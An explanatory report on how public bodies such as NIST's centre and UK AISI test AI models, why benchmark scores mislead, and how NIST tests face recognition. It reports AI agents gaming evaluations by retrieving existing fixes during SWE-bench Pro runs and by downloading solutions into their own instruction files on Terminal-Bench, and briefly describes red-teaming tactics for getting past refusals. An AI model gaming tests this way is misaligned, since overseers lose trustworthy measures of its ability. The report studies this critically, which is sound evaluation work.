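# Testing of AI models by NIST and other public bodies, and what it shows that benchmark scores do not

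## What is external testing of an AI model, and who does it?

External testing of an AI model is testing by a body that neither built nor sells it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and publish many of the results, usually as scores on standard sets of tasks. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that also test these models. The best known are a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science and technology department.

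Private organisations also do external testing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit research group, tests models that are already public for abilities that could speed up AI research. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs the same tests on many developers' models and ranks them.

### Models, systems and benchmarks

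A model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the program on data. An AI system is the working product, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools, filters and standing instructions. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. A tester may examine a model alone, but most people only use the system. US law uses the broader concept, defining artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

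A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. The result is usually a single percentage, which is easy to quote in a launch announcement.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps with little supervision. For example, a coding agent told to fix a fault in a program opens the files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if the fault remains. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions".

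Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, so that a chatbot refuses, for example, to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others work outside the model, such as a filter that scans each reply and blocks dangerous ones before the user sees them.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, is an example. Anyone can test such a model without asking its developer and run it without the developer's filters. A tester who wants more access to a closed model than ordinary customers get needs an agreement with the developer.

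### Standards, tests, certificates and licences

Government "vetting" of AI can mean any of four activities. Writing a standard means defining good practice or acceptable performance in advance. Testing a model means running it and recording what it does. Certifying means declaring, after a test or an audit, that something meets a standard. Licensing means granting permission that is legally required for release.

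Car safety shows clearly how standards, testing, certification and licensing differ. The US road safety agency sets national standards, tests cars by crashing them with dummies inside, and shares the data with the public, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and need no safety approval before selling them. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before it can be sold, which amounts to a licence.

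In AI there is a lot of standard-writing, some testing, a little certification and almost no licensing. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it keeps records. Audit firms certify companies against it, but the certificate covers only the company's procedures, so a company could hold one while its models failed badly under attack. A test produces findings about a particular model, as the US centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did in April 2026. DeepSeek had not needed anyone's permission to release the model.

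### Which body does which

Most standards bodies write standards but don't test anything. The table shows what the six most often mentioned public and standards bodies do with AI models.

| Body | Writes standards or guidance | Tests models | Certifies models | Licenses release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, voluntary | Yes, in selected areas | No | No |
| CAISI, later CAISSI (the centre at NIST) | Yes, voluntary | Yes | No | No |
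| UK AISI | Yes, guidance on testing | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Coordinates a code of practice | Has the power to | No | No, but the Commission can restrict a model already on the market |
| ISO/IEC | Yes | No | No; audit firms certify organisations | No |
| CEN-CENELEC | Yes, European standards | No | No | No |

ISO and IEC are international federations of national standards organisations, and they run a joint committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint AI committee that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Following one of these standards will make it easier for a company to show that it meets the matching part of the law. None of the four organisations has a laboratory that tests AI models.

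The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is the only regulator in the table. It supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. These powers resemble licensing more than anything the American or British body holds, but they apply to models already on the market, and no developer needs the office's approval before a release. (What the law does require of developers is a separate matter.)

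UK AISI started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It mainly tests models, but it has also published technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate the most advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). According to ABC News, the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

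NIST has worked on measurement and standards for more than a century, and most of its AI work is of that kind. It publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and convenes a consortium of outside organisations, which it renamed the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), one of the consortium's six task groups works on a "zero draft" about AI testing and evaluation. A zero draft is an early text that NIST prepares and passes to standards organisations to develop.

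NIST also does testing outside the centre. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division is launching what NIST calls a "sequestered testbed", where researchers can have their systems evaluated on data that NIST withholds. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one such platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

The centre both writes about evaluation and tests models, which is probably why people so often confuse the two in its case. NIST's list of the centre's documents includes a draft on evaluating "uplift" (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it), open for public comment until February 22, 2027, and a paper on the statistics of evaluation results. The same list includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as joint work with UK AISI. The centre also has an agreement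 with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. This is the closest the centre comes to gatekeeping, since a poor result might lose a developer a government customer but would not keep a model from the public.

### The US centre and its three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST in late 2023. The institute drafted guidelines for developers and worked with its British counterpart to test models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within NIST (NIST, 2025). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards, CIO Dive reported. On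 September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". By October 12 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the name most likely changed in the two weeks between. A secretary could rename the centre because it had no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

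CAISSI tests the same kinds of model as CAISI did, despite the latest change of name. Giella explains that under the order, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that the statute already called artificial intelligence. In the AI industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a newcomer could wrongly assume that CAISSI tests only such systems.

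Its mandate has hardly moved since 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce then described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and the present text, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same sentence with "SI" for "AI". Six tasks follow it:

- to develop guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
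- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave;
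- to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and on evaluations;
- to represent US interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The centre's tasks do not include certifying or licensing models. Nor do they mention the word "safety", although Reuters still describes the centre as a unit that evaluates models "for safety and capabilities". The tasks emphasise national security and foreign competitors, which helps explain why so many of the models in its published evaluations are Chinese. The last task fits a little oddly with the others, because the centre must argue for lighter rules on some of the products it tests. Who directs the centre day to day has also changed during 2026, which is relevant to its independence.

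### Public testers run benchmarks too

Public bodies use benchmarks too, and when they do, their tests have many of the same weaknesses as developers' tests. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones largely by running benchmarks on both. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is in effect a benchmark whose data NIST holds. CAISI's statistical paper is about how to analyse evaluation results soundly, a problem that any tester has, and the centre's research blog has a post on cheating in agent evaluations.

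We don't learn much more from a test simply because an outsider ran it. When Artificial Analysis runs a public benchmark on a model through the same interface that customers use, the result is useful because the conditions are the same for every developer and nobody has picked out the flattering results. But the model may have seen the questions in training, and the score still measures only what the benchmark tests.

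It is more useful to compare published scores with tests that have at least one of three features that published scores usually lack. One is secret questions. A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are on the internet, but not on questions the developer has never seen. A test with secret questions is still a benchmark in form, with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, but it is harder for a model to get a high score from memory.

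In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and they adapt to its responses. If the model refuses a request, the attacker rewords it, splits it into harmless-looking parts or hides it inside a document. A fixed list of questions cannot adapt in this way. Red-teaming often produces a working method of attack, which a percentage score cannot describe. The results depend heavily on how skilled the attackers are and how long they have.

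A tester might also get deeper access, either to a model before its public release or to a version that lacks some of its safeguards. Testing the second kind can show what the model could do if those safeguards failed. Only the developer can grant such access to a closed model. The parameters of an open-weight model are already available to anyone with the hardware to run it, so a public body's advantage in testing one comes from its staff and its secret tests.

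## What does a benchmark score tell you, and what does it leave out?

Suppose that a new model scores 91% on a benchmark of programming problems, and a software company concludes that the model will reliably fix faults in the company's own programs. The score itself only shows that the model's answers satisfied the scoring rule on 91% of the problems. To get from there to the company's conclusion, we have to assume six things:

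- clean data: the model had not seen the answers and could not look them up;
- a valid task: the problems call for the ability that the company needs;
- a fair scoring rule: it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones;
- comparable settings: rival models took the test under the same conditions;
- enough questions: the score does not depend much on luck;
- conditions like those of use: the company's work resembles the test.

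Any of these can fail while the others hold. Some failures inflate a score, and others hide ability that a model really has.

### Clean data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can access them during the test. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming for a year and a half, was especially exposed to contamination. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a change, which hidden tests then check. But the projects' histories, including the human fixes, are on the internet, where AI developers gather training data.

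In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark it had created in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that it had not supplied itself. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and repair, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

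OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI did not estimate how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so we can't subtract the effect from the scores. Still, the finding is easier to believe because OpenAI was criticising its own benchmark and its own model.

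A model can also find the answers during the test. Naman Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When the projects' histories were sealed and internet access was restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions may also have lowered scores by blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

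In those runs the models found the answers themselves, a habit that raises separate questions about how models behave in tests. Sometimes the people who enter an agent in a public ranking supply the answers. An agent works through a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, and whoever writes the scaffold can put anything in it. Users who checked entries on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, found several leaks of this kind. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench listed them:

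- OB-1, from a company called OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored inside the agent's program. OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded the folder of tests for each task as part of its setup. QuantFlow called this an accident.
- ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file.

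The maintainers removed OB-1 and Pilot and set the scores of ForgeCode's affected attempts to zero. They now require a full record of every successful attempt and use an AI judge to review them. Inspecting the models' training data would have found none of these leaks.

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret, as CAISI does with a test called PortBench. But some developers may have access to a private benchmark that others don't. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is mostly unpublished, but OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to a subset, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

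### A valid task

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A driving theory exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules but a poor test of whether they can park.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the question so far, examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team narrowed down 46,114 articles from six leading conferences using keywords and a small AI model. Then 29 experts chose the relevant ones by hand and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

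About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many took their questions from existing exams, which can distort the results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score doesn't predict how well a model will perform on problems with harder arithmetic.

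The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish on their own. When two experts coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also be valid even if the article about it doesn't argue that it is.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. But safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Among the capability benchmarks, tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another, so separate scores for the two may measure the same thing.

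The most striking case is BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, perhaps because choosing the right answer means working out what a short passage does and does not establish. But Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report with a new commercial model. A developer could therefore appear to have reduced bias by making a model better at reading. The comparison depends on the researchers' own grouping of the benchmarks by concept, and two safety tests may rank models differently only because their makers had different, equally reasonable ideas of safety. Even then, a reader who sees only the label "safety" can't tell which idea was tested.

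### A fair scoring rule

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that the hidden tests rejected correct work. The company had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read type information in Python code, but the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a programmer who picked any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

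The auditors chose problems on which a model had struggled, so the 59% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the full 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading models were probably near that limit. A score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

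OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not recommend a specific replacement.

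Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro are too easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, though only about 70% of its tasks were sound, so they must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the total. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes, and leaked answers may explain others.

Other demanding benchmarks have similar error rates. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents they tested (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). So the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores were a better guide to which agents were stronger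 than to what share of such tasks an agent could solve.

### Comparable settings

Two developers can run the same benchmark differently, because each chooses the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the computing budget. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Sometimes the set of questions also differs. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties.

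An open-weight model's score also depends on which company's computers it runs on. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through several hosting companies and got different scores, partly because some hosts cut off long answers. An outsider could easily mistake such a fault for a weakness of the model.

A score can also depend on how much memory the test machine has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model, tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a tight limit, the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution, while models that wrote the mathematical code from scratch were unaffected. Anthropic advises scepticism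 about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have published and matched their resource settings.

Identical settings are fair to every model, but they aren't always the best choice. A standard scaffold may not suit any of the models, so it can understate what a model could do in the product its developer sells. Testers have good reason to use a standard scaffold when comparing models and a tailored one when looking for the limit of one model's abilities, so readers need to know which they used.

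### Enough questions

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and another sample of equal difficulty would have produced a slightly different score. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 91%:

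√(0.91 × 0.09 / 198) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 87% to 95%. Comparing two models means allowing for chance error in both scores. If both are near 91%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points, and only a gap of more than about 5.6 points would be statistically significant. A model with 93% has therefore not been shown to be better than a model with 91%. For a 2-point gap to be significant, the benchmark would need about 1,600 questions if scores are near 91%, and about 4,800 if they are near 50%, where chance error is larger. A 2-point gap is therefore often too small to distinguish from chance even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for AI evaluations, points out.

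This calculation treats the two scores as independent. Since both models answer the same questions, a tester who has the individual answers can compare the models question by question, which usually narrows the margin of error. Published tables of percentages don't include the individual answers needed for this comparison.

CAISI's statistical paper, which NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) summarises, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the only random error arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a tester can reduce that error by repeating the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly on these 198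 questions but not on the wider population. The software company needs generalised accuracy, because its own faults are not in the test.

Agents also vary a lot between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, yet most papers report just one run. Repeating questions doesn't replace adding new ones, because ten answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of ten questions. According to *evalci*, standard errors that allow for this can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

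### Conditions like those of use

Even a perfect measurement of generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the test. SWE-bench problems come with a written description and a way to check the result. OpenAI noted in its second audit that in the original projects, the maintainers and the person proposing a change often settled what a repair should do through long exchanges. The benchmark omits those exchanges, though they may be a large part of the job. Only trials with real users can show how much difference leaving them out makes.

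A 91% average also doesn't justify the word "reliably". One model might get the same 91% of questions right every time, while another might have a 91% chance on every question. A company could learn which jobs to keep away from the first model, but it would have to check everything the second one did. NIST found a difference of this sort between two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. When the models repeated the same question, their answers were fairly consistent on word problems about small tables but varied more on whether an argument was logically valid.

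Occasional mistakes matter more in long jobs. If a job has ten steps, a model has a 91% chance of success at each, and one mistake spoils the result, the model will complete the job only about 39% of the time (0.91 to the power of 10). An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but an average score on short questions does not show whether a model can do this.

### Saturation

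A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest result achieved on it, so close together that their scores no longer show which is better. GPQA Diamond is a current example. As of September 1, 2026, the top three models on the *GPQA Diamond* ranking from Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, and the top 17 were within about 3 points of one another. Even the gap between first and seventeenth is not statistically significant by the calculation above. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

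Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common this is across 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the trend was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of age groups.

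The figure of 29 is less reliable than the order in which the benchmarks rank, because it depends heavily on how questions are counted. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so they would count GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as about 14. With the Vals AI scores, that gives an index of 0.97, which is very high saturation. Counting all 198 questions gives 0.64, which they class as moderate. When they counted every question in all their benchmarks, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same class.

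They also found that benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to draw a conclusion from. Keeping questions private should do more to prevent memorisation than saturation, since a model that has really improved will saturate a private test too.

Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, or that the remaining questions are faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified. Either way, developers must move to a new benchmark, which makes comparisons with older models harder. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one of the hosts says that most benchmarks last only months.

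### Selective reporting

Selective reporting happens when a developer chooses to publish scores and settings that make its model look better. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A developer that runs thirty of them and publishes only its ten best scores has reported nothing false, but readers will probably overestimate the model. A developer can also try several scaffolds and publish only the best result.

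Outright exaggeration of scores seems to be rare. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for the best models of eight developers with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. OpenAI, for example, reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and the eighth, for Mistral, came from a third party that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged a little over a point higher. That could be chance, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could not have detected a small, consistent exaggeration.

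The comparison covers one widely used benchmark, where an inflated score would be easy to expose. It provides no evidence about scores that developers never published.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap to run. Running GPT-5.6 Sol once through the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would cost less than $20 at the prices and answer lengths that Vals AI lists. Paying a team of experts to attack the same model for a week would cost thousands of times as much. Because benchmark tasks are fixed, anyone can also repeat the test on the next model and compare the results, which is much harder to do with an open-ended investigation.

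Outsiders can also check public benchmarks. The SWE-bench project publishes records of the runs behind its leaderboard. NIST notes in its advice on preventing cheating in evaluations that when someone discovered agents could find answers in a project's history, outsiders could use those records to check how much this had affected the results. People found most of the faults described above because they could read the tasks, the tests or the records. A secret test may contain just as many errors, but fewer people are able to find them.

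Benchmarks track broad progress well. GPT-3.5 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best models now score 95%. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, and contamination is unlikely to explain most of it, because models have improved on many other tests too. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, had a median correlation of 0.68. Epoch AI also combines results from 59 benchmarks into a single index of general capability, which it now reports for 264 models. An error in any one benchmark has little effect on the index.

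Desai and colleagues found this same pattern of agreement among capability tests. It makes it hard to claim that a particular benchmark measures only "reasoning", but it helps show whether this year's models are generally more capable than last year's. The software company can therefore reasonably use benchmark scores to draw up a shortlist, but it should then try the shortlisted models on its own software faults.

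Some weaknesses can be fixed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 corrects tasks, drops saturated ones and sets time and memory limits using the method Anthropic proposed. CAISI has drafted voluntary guidance on running benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

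## Why should a public body do the testing?

Private groups such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and METR already test other companies' models, so fixing benchmarks doesn't require a government. The case for a public tester rests on four things it is supposed to have: no commercial stake in the result, the standing to give rival developers the same test, access to classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, and the power to keep test data secret for years.

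### No commercial stake

A developer makes money from a high score, and private testers can depend on developers for funding. OpenAI, for example, paid for the development of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI uses to test OpenAI's models. Taxpayers fund NIST. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains that companies from any country can enter its tests of face recognition software free of charge. NIST's income therefore doesn't depend on which company does best.

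But a government can want a particular result even when it has nothing to sell. British police use face recognition to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the system for the Home Office, the interior ministry. Quinn, of the news site DIGIT, reported that the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Nobody had told the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, about the bias earlier. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in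 the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The laboratory seems to have done its job. The problem was with the bodies that used the system, and a government that both commissions tests and uses the product will often be in that position. (*Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), since published by the Home Office, summarises the laboratory's tests on an algorithm for a new national service.) The US centre has a different interest, because its mandate includes assessing how American AI compares with that of adversaries. This makes it hardly a neutral judge between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

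### The same test for rivals

Published scores are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own settings. A single tester that runs every model the same way solves this, but that tester need not be public. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI already test rival models under uniform conditions, and they can probably do it faster than a public body. Speed matters because most benchmarks last only months. Public laboratories also sometimes stop testing, as NIST did with its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The face tests were running again by early 2026.

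A public body may still be better at getting companies to take part. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition covered 99 developers, which NIST called "a majority of the industry", although nobody had to enter. Perhaps they joined because governments buy a lot of face recognition software and look at NIST's results. The leading AI developers have many other customers, so a NIST ranking may matter less to them.

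### Classified knowledge

Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work requires knowledge, much of which is secret by law. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies can write the questions and mark the answers, but a private group can do so only if the government clears its staff and shares the material. This is the hardest of the four advantages for private testers to match. It applies to only a few subjects, though, because much of what a model could teach a hacker or a would-be poisoner is in the open literature.

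Testers need skill in elicitation as well as knowledge of the subject. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A weapons scientist who uses a model clumsily will underestimate how dangerous it is. Many of the people with this skill work for AI developers or for private groups such as METR, and a government has to compete with both to hire them. The US centre must do so on a small budget. Its mandate also mentions only unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so it depends on other agencies for classified ones.

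Private testers may even get more access to AI companies than public bodies do. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI developers have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, although, as its title suggests, access alone doesn't guarantee useful results.

A classified result is also hard for anyone else to check. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". People who are told the result of a classified test have little except institutional faith to rely on. The US government has withheld key documents about even its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

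### Keeping test data secret

A secret test loses much of its value once the questions leak, and developers have good reason to want them. A public laboratory can keep the questions under government security rules, and it has no model of its own to train on them. It can also test on material that nobody could publish, such as passport photographs.

Cryptography may soon give private testers similar protection. Google DeepMind is piloting "double-blind" evaluations, which run private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents them as a way to build trust in those benchmarks. The aim is presumably that the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's parameters. If this works, it will matter less who holds the questions. Whoever holds them, outsiders can't check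 a secret test for faults.

### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, and these tests are the best precedent for public testing of AI. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to NIST's published interface, encrypts the software and sends it to NIST. NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its own computers as on the developer's, then runs it on photographs the developer never sees.

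*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules that protect the test. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test photographs. If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the reports. A developer can usually submit new software only once every four months, partly to limit how far it can tune the software to the test by trial and error. NIST publishes the results by name and updates its reports whenever another algorithm finishes. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) explains that the results are measurements and do not certify the software.

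### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Face recognition software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive, or false match, is a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. On a phone, a false negative means the owner has to try again, while a false positive unlocks the phone for a stranger. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

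*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at the US border. Each came with the person's age, sex and either race or country of birth.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates were also 2 to 5 times higher for women than for men. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

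Not every algorithm had these gaps. Several from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and a few companies' search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives. Because the algorithms varied so much, Grother and colleagues chose not to average their results. They told owners of face recognition systems to "know their algorithm", which owners can only do if the results name each algorithm.

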